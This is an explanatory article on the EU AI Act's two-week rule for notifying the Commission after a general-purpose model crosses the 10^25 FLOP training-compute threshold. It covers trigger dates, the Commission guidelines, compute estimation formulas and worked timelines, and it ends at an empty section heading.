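# Reporting deadlines after an AI model crosses a compute or capability threshold

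## Thresholds, clocks and reports: the basic ideas

Some AI rules require a developer to tell a public authority, within a fixed time, that one of its models has become very large or very capable. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, for example, a company whose model passes a set amount of computation in training has at most two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. Rules elsewhere tie reports to a product release, a calendar date or an accident.

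Suppose a company settles its plan for a language model in February and starts training on 1 March. It has 20,000 chips, expects training to take three months, and plans to use about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a count of calculations. The two weeks it has to tell the regulator could start when managers settle the plan, when training begins, when the running total passes the threshold in April, or when somebody adds up the logs in June. The choice moves the deadline by months and affects whether anyone outside the company could ever prove that a notice came late.

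### Counting computation

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs while it trains a model. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed.

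At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks. Chips in a real training run operate well below their top speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the company's 20,000 chips are A100s running at 40 per cent of top speed, they perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a week and pass 10^25 in the seventh week, around 16 April.

Three amounts recur in the rules:

- 10^23 FLOP. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this is the indicative sign that a model counts as "general-purpose" at all, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text.
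- 10^25 FLOP. Above this amount the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Such systemic-risk models carry the heaviest duties, the two-week notice among them.
- 10^26 FLOP. The United States used this figure in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on their largest models. The order has since lapsed by revocation, but California has written the same figure into a law of its own.

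Raising the exponent by one means ten times the computation and roughly ten times the cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. These figures assume what they call a rather optimistic rental price and leave out staff and experiments.

The thresholds are fixed, but the compute used in notable training runs grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about twenty months, according to Heim and Koessler. As of July 2024, they could name one model on the EU market with an officially reported figure above 10^25, and a handful more that outsiders estimated to be above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass this threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

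### Why compute, and why only as a first filter

A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually judged by tests, above which duties or promised safeguards apply. One example is the point at which a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Such a threshold directly addresses the underlying concern, which is what a model can do rather than how much computation it uses. But it is hard to apply early, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The result also depends on how hard the testers work to draw the ability out.

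A model's training compute can be known much earlier than its abilities. A large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so companies work out how much compute it will use before they begin. Because compute tracks cost, a compute threshold also mostly excludes small firms and university groups. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design, which no test of ability allows.

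Compute is linked to ability by scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls in a regular way across many models as training compute rises. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with error, error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of the three correlations is perfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They also cite estimates that enhancements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

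The computer scientist Sara Hooker went further in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and ability was becoming less predictable, that smaller models often beat larger ones, and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific justification. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. (Heim also co-wrote this study, so it is not independent of his other work.) They reply that the threshold need not catch every model, because the Commission can also decide to place a smaller one in the systemic-risk class. That seems a fair answer to the worry about missed models, but it does little to address the criticism that the number is arbitrary. Erben and colleagues would also raise the threshold to 10^26, because they think 10^25 includes too many older models that probably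 pose no systemic risk.

Heim and Koessler's claim is fairly modest, and it survives the criticism. They hold that a regulator should use compute only as an initial filter. The cruder the measure, the less costly and less final the duties it triggers should be. So a compute threshold can properly oblige a company to notify the authorities and examine its model closely. Capability tests should then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the company can drop any precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Regulators already work this way in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their risks.

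This paper gives the fullest statement of the filter idea, but the American order and the AI Act had both set their numbers before it appeared, so it is better read as a rationale for those rules than as their source. The AI Act combines the two kinds of threshold. Its legal test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and crossing the 10^25 compute threshold creates a presumption that the model meets that test, which the company may try to rebut.

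Compute works better than capability tests as a filter largely because the compute figure is available sooner than test results. That advantage is lost if the notice arrives after the model is on sale, because by then the regulator could have read the launch announcement and tested the product. Anyone who defends compute thresholds on Heim and Koessler's grounds therefore needs an early report and has to accept that it will contain an estimate.

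### The parts of a reporting rule

A rule of this kind has six parts. The middle column below gives the question each part covers. The right-hand column gives the answer under EU rules, taken from the consolidated legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page and from the Commission's guidelines.

| Part | Question | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which models fall under the rule? | Those above 10^25 FLOP |
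| Trigger | What starts the clock? | The model meets the threshold, or "it becomes known" that it will |
| Window | How long does the developer have? | No delay, and two weeks at most |
| Recipient | Who gets the report? | The European Commission |
| Contents | What must it show? | The compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it |
| Sanction | What does silence cost? | A possible fine, and a Commission decision placing the model in the systemic-risk class |

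A reporting window means little without knowing what starts the clock, although arguments about such rules tend to focus on the window because two weeks sounds strict. A journalist could check a deadline set two weeks after a product launch, but checking one set two weeks after a company's planners became confident of a number would require internal emails and spreadsheets. Keeping the same threshold and window but starting the clock at release would make the rule far easier to enforce, but the regulator would learn nothing from it while training was under way.

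Penalties can also take effect later than the duty to report. EU companies have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but it gained its powers to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For about a year, a company that missed the two-week deadline broke the law but faced no immediate prospect of a fine.

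### What early notice is for

The most practical reason for early notice is that testing a frontier model takes preparation. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its test systems and find experts, and so needs notice at least four weeks before the model is finished. Early notice is more important when the regulator has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers were about to begin. A unit of that size can hardly keep a team ready for every model that might appear.

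Some duties also apply before a model is finished. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities. It expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks and protect the model from theft throughout that life, and even a half-trained model is valuable to a thief. A regulator that first hears of the model at launch has had no chance to ask about these duties during training.

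Authorities can also learn which company is training a model and at what scale, even from a notice that contains only one number and a paragraph on method. No public source reliably provides this information, because companies keep much of their development process private.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a first report made before training may be of limited value for judging risk, because there is no model to examine yet. They suggest reporting in stages, with a short notice once the company has committed chips to the training run, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final.

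### Four dates

The question of when to report involves four dates that people conflate in everyday speech. The crossing is when the model passes the threshold, whether or not anyone notices. Measurement is when somebody works out the total. Knowledge is when the developer knows, or a reasonably careful developer would have known, that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The report is when the notice reaches the regulator.

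The company with 20,000 chips shows how far apart they can lie. Suppose its year goes like this:

- 8 February: managers approve the plan and reserve the chips, with an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP (knowledge).
- 1 March: training starts.
- 16 April: the running total passes 10^25 (crossing).
- 1 June: training ends.
- 11 June: an engineer totals the logs (measurement).
- 18 June: the company notifies the regulator (report).

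If the two-week window runs from measurement, the company has a week left to notify. If it runs from the crossing, the notice was due on 30 April and is seven weeks late. If it runs from knowledge, the notice was due on 22 February, before training started, and is nearly four months late. The Commission's guidelines point to the February date, since under them providers should estimate the total compute before the run and notify based on that estimate.

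Knowledge is also the hardest of the four to establish. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be confident that it will cross the threshold once it has committed its resources to the final run, but in their study that moment falls anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training begins. A year ahead, when the company is still planning data centres, it has only a rough idea of the total compute. Without the words "or would have known", a company could postpone its deadline by deliberately not calculating the total.

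The date is harder to fix when a company extends its training plan. Suppose the plan had come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit, so the company sent no notice. In May its researchers decide to add a long stage of further training, which counts towards the EU total. The company might be said to know that the model will cross the limit on the day of that decision, or some weeks later, when a projection first shows the total going over. The total is also uncertain. Erben and colleagues note that two accepted ways of estimating training compute can differ by up to a factor of two. The model may have crossed the limit in April by one method, before anyone thought of extending the run, but only in the summer by the other.

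## The European Union's two-week rule

The two-week rule is in Article 52 of the AI Act. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that plans its training run with any care will know before the model crosses the threshold, so its two weeks start when it knows. If a company never calculated the run's total compute, its two weeks start on the day the running total passes 10^25 FLOP, even if nobody notices.

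The provider must notify "without delay" and within two weeks at the latest, so a company with a finished estimate may not hold it back for thirteen days. It is unclear how short a pause counts as delay, though a regulator seems unlikely to fine a provider for filing on day ten.

### Which models need a notice

In its guidelines, the European Commission recognises only two triggers for a notice: reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and heavily modifying somebody else's systemic-risk model. A very capable model built with less compute therefore doesn't need a notice on the basis of ability alone, even though the threshold only creates a presumption about ability. This applies until the Commission adopts a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) that adds other tests.

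A company that modifies such a model using more than a third of the original training compute becomes the provider of the result and has to notify. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This fallback can be much stricter than the real test. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knew this would have to notify above about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the fallback threshold.

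Under the guidelines, original developers apply Article 52 by estimating a model's compute before the large pre-training run and notifying on the basis of that estimate. This follows the reasoning in recital 112, one of the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs, that companies allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider can go ahead without notifying, but it must track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

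A provider might release a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and train it further the following year. The Commission treats everything a provider later does to its own model as part of the same model's life, so the count continues from 8 × 10^24 and the two-week period can start long after launch. One notice also seems to cover every later version built on the same pre-training run, although this is not explicit in the guidelines.

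When the rule took effect on 2 August 2025, providers that had trained, were training or were planning a systemic-risk model for later release had two weeks, until 16 August, to give notice. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, including this rule.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect to defend its own interpretation.

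### What "becomes known" means

The phrase "it becomes known" doesn't specify who must know. It could mean the engineer who runs the projection, the managers who approve the budget, or outside analysts who estimate a figure from chip orders. The European Commission takes it to mean the provider, and asks what the provider "can reasonably foresee". That helps with companies that avoid doing the calculation, because they can still foresee a total they haven't calculated.

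The guidelines also lower the degree of certainty needed to trigger a notice. Article 52 requires the provider to know that the model *will* meet the threshold, while under the guidelines a notice may be due once this is "reasonably likely". For example, a company that has not decided how long to run the last stage might have a 60 per cent chance of going over 10^25. It should probably notify now on the Commission's reading, even though it does not yet know that the model will meet the threshold, as the Act requires. A company contesting a fine would probably make that argument first.

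The Commission has the better argument when a company has reserved chips for a run at twice the threshold, because little doubt remains by then and recital 112 describes exactly this situation. Its argument is weaker for plans near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider that honestly plans for 9 × 10^24 FLOP could end up using 1.1 × 10^25 even though its estimate was acceptable. It would be odd to say that this provider knew all along that it would cross the threshold.

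A company near the threshold has good reason to notify the Commission anyway. Failing to file a required notice can lead to a fine, while Article 52 contains no penalty for filing an unnecessary one. The main drawback of over-reporting is that the company reveals its plans to the Commission earlier than it had to.

### When developers know

A study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, is the most detailed public attempt to establish when a developer has this knowledge. It divides a model's development into six stages and sets out what the developer knows at each one.

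| Stage | When | What the developer has | Drawback of a notice at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, rough size, amount of data | Compute estimate still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results from smaller test runs | Method may still change |
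| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Company has already committed large resources |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute total | Too late for prevention |

They choose resource commitment as the best time for the notice and argue that this satisfies Article 52 because it is the earliest practical point at which knowledge becomes reasonably certain.

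The study's timings are inconsistent. In its table, developers commit resources between a few days and two weeks before training. In the executive summary, they reach sufficient certainty one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. Yet the study recommends a first notice when the company settles its compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". According to the table, many developers would still be running scaling experiments at that point and might change the plan. A notice that early is best understood as a proposal for a better rule. It would be hard to derive from the words "becomes known", since the study also finds that developers do not usually know until later.

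Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind all these figures is thin. They had limited public information about development timelines and some informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They inferred the rest from the cost of a run, which no company would take on without planning. That inference supports the claim that developers know before they start, but a regulator cannot use it to establish whether a particular company knew on 8 February or on 20 February. Erben and colleagues add that they would have made different recommendations a year earlier, because the field had changed so much.

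For an ordinary training run, this uncertainty may not matter much to the regulator. A developer that becomes certain three weeks before training must notify the AI Office at least a week before the start, while one that becomes certain a week before training can wait until a week after the start. If the run lasts three months, the AI Office hears of the model about fourteen weeks before training ends in the first case and twelve weeks in the second. Both periods are much longer than the four weeks of preparation that the study uses as its example. The exact date of knowledge is important for proving that a notice was late, but much less so for getting the test systems ready.

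Two newer training practices make the timing tighter. A developer can put an existing model through a very large stage of further training, for instance on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The developer then has no new architecture to design and may need fewer experiments, so less time passes between the decision and the finished model, and two weeks is a larger share of that time. Other developers may move to continuous training, where they keep updating a model and no single run has a clear beginning. For them, Erben and colleagues suggest tying the notice to the moment when the provider commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period. The guidelines contain no such rule. Their general duty to monitor compute covers continuous training but leaves the provider to decide when its projection has become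 firm.

### What an early notice can contain

The European Commission asks in particular for the compute estimate and the method behind it. Erben and colleagues would have the provider send considerably more:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- the expected efficiency of those chips, and the numerical precision
- the estimation method, with its assumptions and the experiments behind them
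- minimum and maximum scenarios for the length of the run
- a timeline with milestones and the expected completion date

The completion date is the most useful item on this list for a regulator that wants to prepare, but the Commission's guidelines do not mention it. A provider could send a correct notice with a figure of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and a paragraph on method, and the AI Office would still have to ask when the model would be ready. It could do so informally, since the Commission encourages informal contact during training. But because the rule exists partly to give the regulator time to prepare, it should require the date.

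Neither version of the notice would show how dangerous the model is, since there is nothing to test before training. The study mentions in passing that regulators could have the provider predict, before the main run, how the finished model will score on certain tests. The predictions would not reveal the model's real abilities, but comparing them with the later results would show whether the provider understands what it is building.

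This study was part of expert work that, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025), informed the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines adopt the estimate before training but not the staged reports that Erben and colleagues propose. Article 52 provides for one notification, so the AI Office has to learn about the finished model through other duties.

This division of labour seems reasonable. An early notice takes the provider little extra work, since it has already made the estimate for its own budget, and the AI Office loses little if the figure later changes.

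### Contesting the classification

Along with its notice, a provider can argue that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider has to supply the evidence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can try to show either that the model does not match the most advanced models or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason.

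Safety measures do not count as such a reason. In the European Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. A provider therefore cannot use effective safeguards as grounds for avoiding the duty to manage that risk.

The argument about ability is more promising, and it becomes easier to make over time. The legal comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the Commission accepts that this level will rise, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it. A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the most advanced in 2023, but a few years later its provider can plausibly argue that it is well behind. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, which favours those just above it. But the arguments must meet a demanding standard by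 "manifestly" calling the presumption into question. If tens of models cross the threshold, as Bertuzzi expected in April 2026, this exceptional procedure could become routine.

Providers have to present their arguments with the notification, which is usually due before the model exists. The Commission accepts forecasts of test scores, for example from scaling analyses, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. Erben and colleagues think this case will be hard to make before training and suggest comparing the model with existing ones of similar design. Article 52 gives providers no separate opportunity to argue their case if the finished model turns out weaker than expected. Its reassessment procedure applies to models that the Commission has designated on its own assessment.

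A provider that contests its model's classification must still comply with the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends a draft decision and gives the provider access to the file and a chance to respond. The duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold if the Commission rejects the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, so a provider that was right may still have had to comply for months.

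Early notice can also help the provider. Suppose the company with 20,000 chips files its notice on 20 February, with arguments that its model should not be classed as a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments by the end of March, before the model crosses the threshold on 16 April, the heavier duties never apply. If the Commission accepts them on 1 July, the company will have had to meet those duties for eleven weeks. If the company waits until June to notify, it misses the deadline and cannot get an answer before the crossing.

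After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse the decision.

### When a provider stays silent

If the Commission discovers an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model as a systemic-risk model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties then date from the day the model crossed the threshold, not the day of the decision. If the company with 20,000 chips had kept quiet and the Commission had designated its model in November, the company would have been under the systemic-risk duties since 16 April. It would have broken the notification rule and would also have to answer for any risk assessment or security work it had failed to do in those seven months.

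This backdating strengthens the rule. A regulator may never be able to prove which day a company knew its total compute, because that depends on internal documents. It has a better chance of using the number of chips and the length of the training run to estimate when the model passed 10^25 FLOP. A provider that successfully hides what it knew can still be liable for any duties it neglected after the model crossed the threshold.

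The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The duties then begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal.

This kind of designation can start with the Commission or with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The main outside source of alerts was therefore barely in place during the first year of the two-week rule.

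A provider's obligations are less clear just before the crossing. The Commission expects providers to manage systemic risk from the start of pre-training, but it also writes that a model enters the systemic-risk class only when it meets the condition. In the example, this uncertainty covers the weeks from 1 March to 16 April, when the company has already told the Commission that its model will cross but it has not yet done so. A sensible provider would have its security in place by 1 March anyway.

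### Models kept for internal use

The duties in Article 52 fall on providers, which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read strictly, these definitions mean that a company in the middle of a training run is not yet the provider of the model it is training, which is hard to reconcile with a notice due before the run begins.

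The Commission solves this by looking at what the company intends. Its FAQ says providers must notify it of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". The duty to notify therefore also depends on a plan to offer the model in the EU, a condition the usual summaries of the rule omit. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP purely for research has a decent argument that it need not report the model. If it later decides to sell the model in Europe, the two weeks would presumably run from that decision, since the model would have crossed the compute threshold long before.

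The European Commission considers a model to be on the market, even if it is never sold, when a company uses it internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that does the fraud checks behind a payment service would probably meet the first condition, and one that screens job applicants in Europe would meet the second.

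The guidelines don't settle whether the rule covers a model that an AI company uses only to help its own researchers, for example by writing code or producing training data for the next model. This work is arguably essential to the company's products, but "providing" a product suggests running and delivering it, and a company would surely argue that this doesn't include developing the next one. If the rule doesn't cover such use, a developer could use its most powerful model in-house for months without having to notify the Commission, even though outsiders generally know least about such models.

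This is a real gap in a rule meant to give early warning, but a developer that plans to release the model at some point cannot rely on it. Its notice is due when it knows that the model will cross the threshold, however long it means to keep the model in-house first. The gap helps companies that have no plan to release and those willing to claim falsely that they had none. The second group may be hard to catch, since the regulator would have to prove an intention as well as a date.

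### What follows the notice

Providers file their notices through EU SEND, the European Commission's secure platform for submitting documents. They also use it to request reassessment and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The documents a provider submits next depend on whether it has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter submit a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report on the particular model. A provider that has not signed must report how it intends to comply by other means. The European Commission warns that such providers may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will understand less about how they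 work.

These documents supply much of the information that an early notice lacks. They are closer than the notice to the later stages in Erben and colleagues' proposal, because the provider can describe a real model and what it has done about the risks. The Code does not cover the notice itself. Signing the Code helps a provider show that it meets its documentation, copyright and risk-management duties under Articles 53 and 55, but the provider must still give notice under Article 52 within two weeks.

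### The rule in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744). The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which led to some confusion about what else had changed, but it kept the two-week rule as it was. The amendments in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026) skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so they did not change the threshold in Article 51 or the procedure in Article 52. The European Commission's consolidated version of 27 July 2026 also marks no changes in Article 52.

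The threshold could change through the Omnibus, but Article 51 also allows the Commission to adjust it by delegated act, without a new law. As of April 2026, Bertuzzi reported no commitment to do so. Anyone who needs the current figure for a training run will need to check for a delegated act as well as for amendments to the Act.

The case for raising the threshold is largely about how many models it covers. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even its low end exceeds the number they think the regulator should examine. At 10^26, their preferred figure, the company with 20,000 chips would not have to notify at all, and the Commission could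 bring its model under the rules only by designating it.

One argument for lowering the threshold instead is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year, and a higher one would let through more still. Erben and colleagues would accept this and rely on designation for the smaller models. Whether that is wise depends on how well the Commission can spot such models without a notice, which nobody has yet been able to test.

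One proposal is to review the threshold twice a year. The main difficulty this creates for the two-week rule is that training runs last two to six months, so the threshold could change during a run. A provider might notify in February and find by May that it no longer had to, or learn halfway through training that a lowered threshold now covered its model. Under the same proposal, regulators would publish expected ranges in advance so that companies could plan around them.

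The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for first publishing it. An unofficial website has claimed that a list appeared in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed. In its August 2026 announcement, the Commission highlighted a list of more than 180 signatories to its separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but did not mention a list of systemic-risk models. Without a public list, only the Commission and the provider know whether a notice arrived. Rivals, journalists or former employees could check a published list and notice that a model was missing.

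## Measuring training compute and dating the crossing

To comply with the two-week rule, a provider must know how much compute its model will use and roughly when the total will pass 10^25 FLOP. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describes two ways to estimate the total but no method for dating the crossing, so a provider must derive the date from the same figures.

### Two ways to estimate the total

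The first method starts from the chips and multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips actually reach.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the cluster mixes several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

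Utilisation is the hardest of these for outsiders to know. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Breakdowns have little effect on it. While Meta was training Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but these failures lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent.

The peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's H100 reaches 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally at any precision, so a company that switches to 8-bit training at the same utilisation reaches the threshold in about half the time. Counting operations equally seems fair, since Erben and colleagues report that precision makes only a marginal difference to a model's abilities when the number of operations is the same.

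The second method starts from the model's design. In general, the provider multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense transformers, the language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, this comes to roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The factor of six arises because, for each token, running it through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

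Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this formula for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. That implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent more. For newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should include only the parameters used for each token.

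The second formula also makes it easy to date a crossing. A dense model with 405 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens, so the company can look up the day training reached that token count.

Providers may choose either method, or another one of similar accuracy. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They wanted providers to report both estimates and use a mean of the two, but the Commission did not adopt this requirement. The main text of their study recommends the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean, though the results would be close.

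### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It gives examples rather than a complete list, and says that the exclusions may change as technology develops.

| Compute used for | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in pre-training or later | Yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic data for training, including samples that the company discards | Yes |
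| Training other weights (stored parameters) that the company merges into the model or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one | No |
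| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can add a lot to the compute total. In the Commission's example, a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the company needed them all to find the ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the samples are equally long and the model that generates them is also the one being trained, generation uses 200 units of compute and training uses 60. A provider that applied 6 × P × D to only the ten chosen samples would miss about three-quarters of the compute in this stage.

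The ratio can be far more extreme. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language models can also learn from large numbers of their own attempts.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They argue that other developers could reuse the data, and that an auditor can hardly tell how much of a dataset is synthetic or what generated it. They would still count this compute when the data depends on the current state of the model being trained, as in AlphaGo Zero. The Commission could not exclude this compute as easily, because recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A company that buys a private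 synthetic dataset should apparently count the compute used to generate it, but may not know how much the seller used.

It is also unclear when this compute joins the total. If a company generates data in March and decides in September to train on it, the compute might count from March, because it "will contribute", or from September, because until then the company could still have discarded the data as a failed experiment. The same question arises when a company merges two models, which could add several times 10^24 FLOP to the total in an afternoon with little new computation. A company just over the threshold might also publish its synthetic data and argue that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. The guidelines don't specify whether this argument would hold if the company had already trained on the data.

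The exclusions are hard to apply with the hardware method because a chip's activity log covers everything the chip does. Erben and colleagues point out that companies cannot currently measure utilisation separately for two programs sharing a chip. A provider that runs its evaluations on the training cluster can either subtract an estimate of that work or accept a total that is somewhat too high. Accepting the higher total is safer, because at worst the provider gives notice early.

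### Dating the crossing of a large run

Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. Suppose another company starts a run on the same number of chips on 1 March and gets 40 per cent utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster's daily compute is:

16,384 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total passes 10^25 on day 18, or 18 March. A run the size of Llama 3.1's would take about 68 days at this rate, so it would cross the threshold roughly a quarter of the way through.

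An outsider who knew only the start date and the number of chips could date the crossing much less precisely. It would fall on day 36 at 20 per cent utilisation and on day 12 at 60 per cent.

The provider has better information, but the Commission only requires an estimate that the provider judges to be accurate within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the true total is exactly 10^25 FLOP, acceptable estimates range from 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24, to 10^25 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25. The 16,384 chips take about 12 days to get from the lower figure to the higher one, nearly the whole two-week window.

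Two careful engineers could therefore record dates 11 days apart. If one uses a method that overestimates compute by the full margin allowed, she records the crossing on 13 March. If her colleague's method underestimates it by the full margin, he records the crossing on 24 March. Counting two weeks from those dates, she would file by 27 March and he would file by 7 April. If the clock ran from the actual crossing, the deadline would be 1 April, so he would file six days late using an estimate that the Commission considers acceptable.

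This disagreement shouldn't delay the notice for a run as large as Llama 3.1's, because the provider has to estimate the total before training and a 30 per cent error couldn't bring 3.8 × 10^25 below the threshold. The date still matters for the heavier systemic-risk duties, which begin at the crossing. For notification, the margin matters mainly when the provider's forecast lies between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, because an acceptable estimate could then be on the wrong side of the threshold.

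The margin exists because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. A provider cannot use it to raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A company that reported 9 × 10^24, knowing that its method underestimated compute by 20 per cent, could probably foresee that the real total would exceed 10^25.

Larger clusters make the crossing easier to date. In July 2024, xAI's Memphis cluster became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run on that many chips would use about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day and cross the threshold on the third day. For such a run, the 30 per cent margin covers only about two days.

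If a company using the larger cluster waited until the crossing and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it would have trained its model to about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP by then. On the smaller cluster, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^25. The notice before training is therefore especially useful for the largest developers, even though the dates of their crossings are the easiest to determine.

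### Crossings after pre-training

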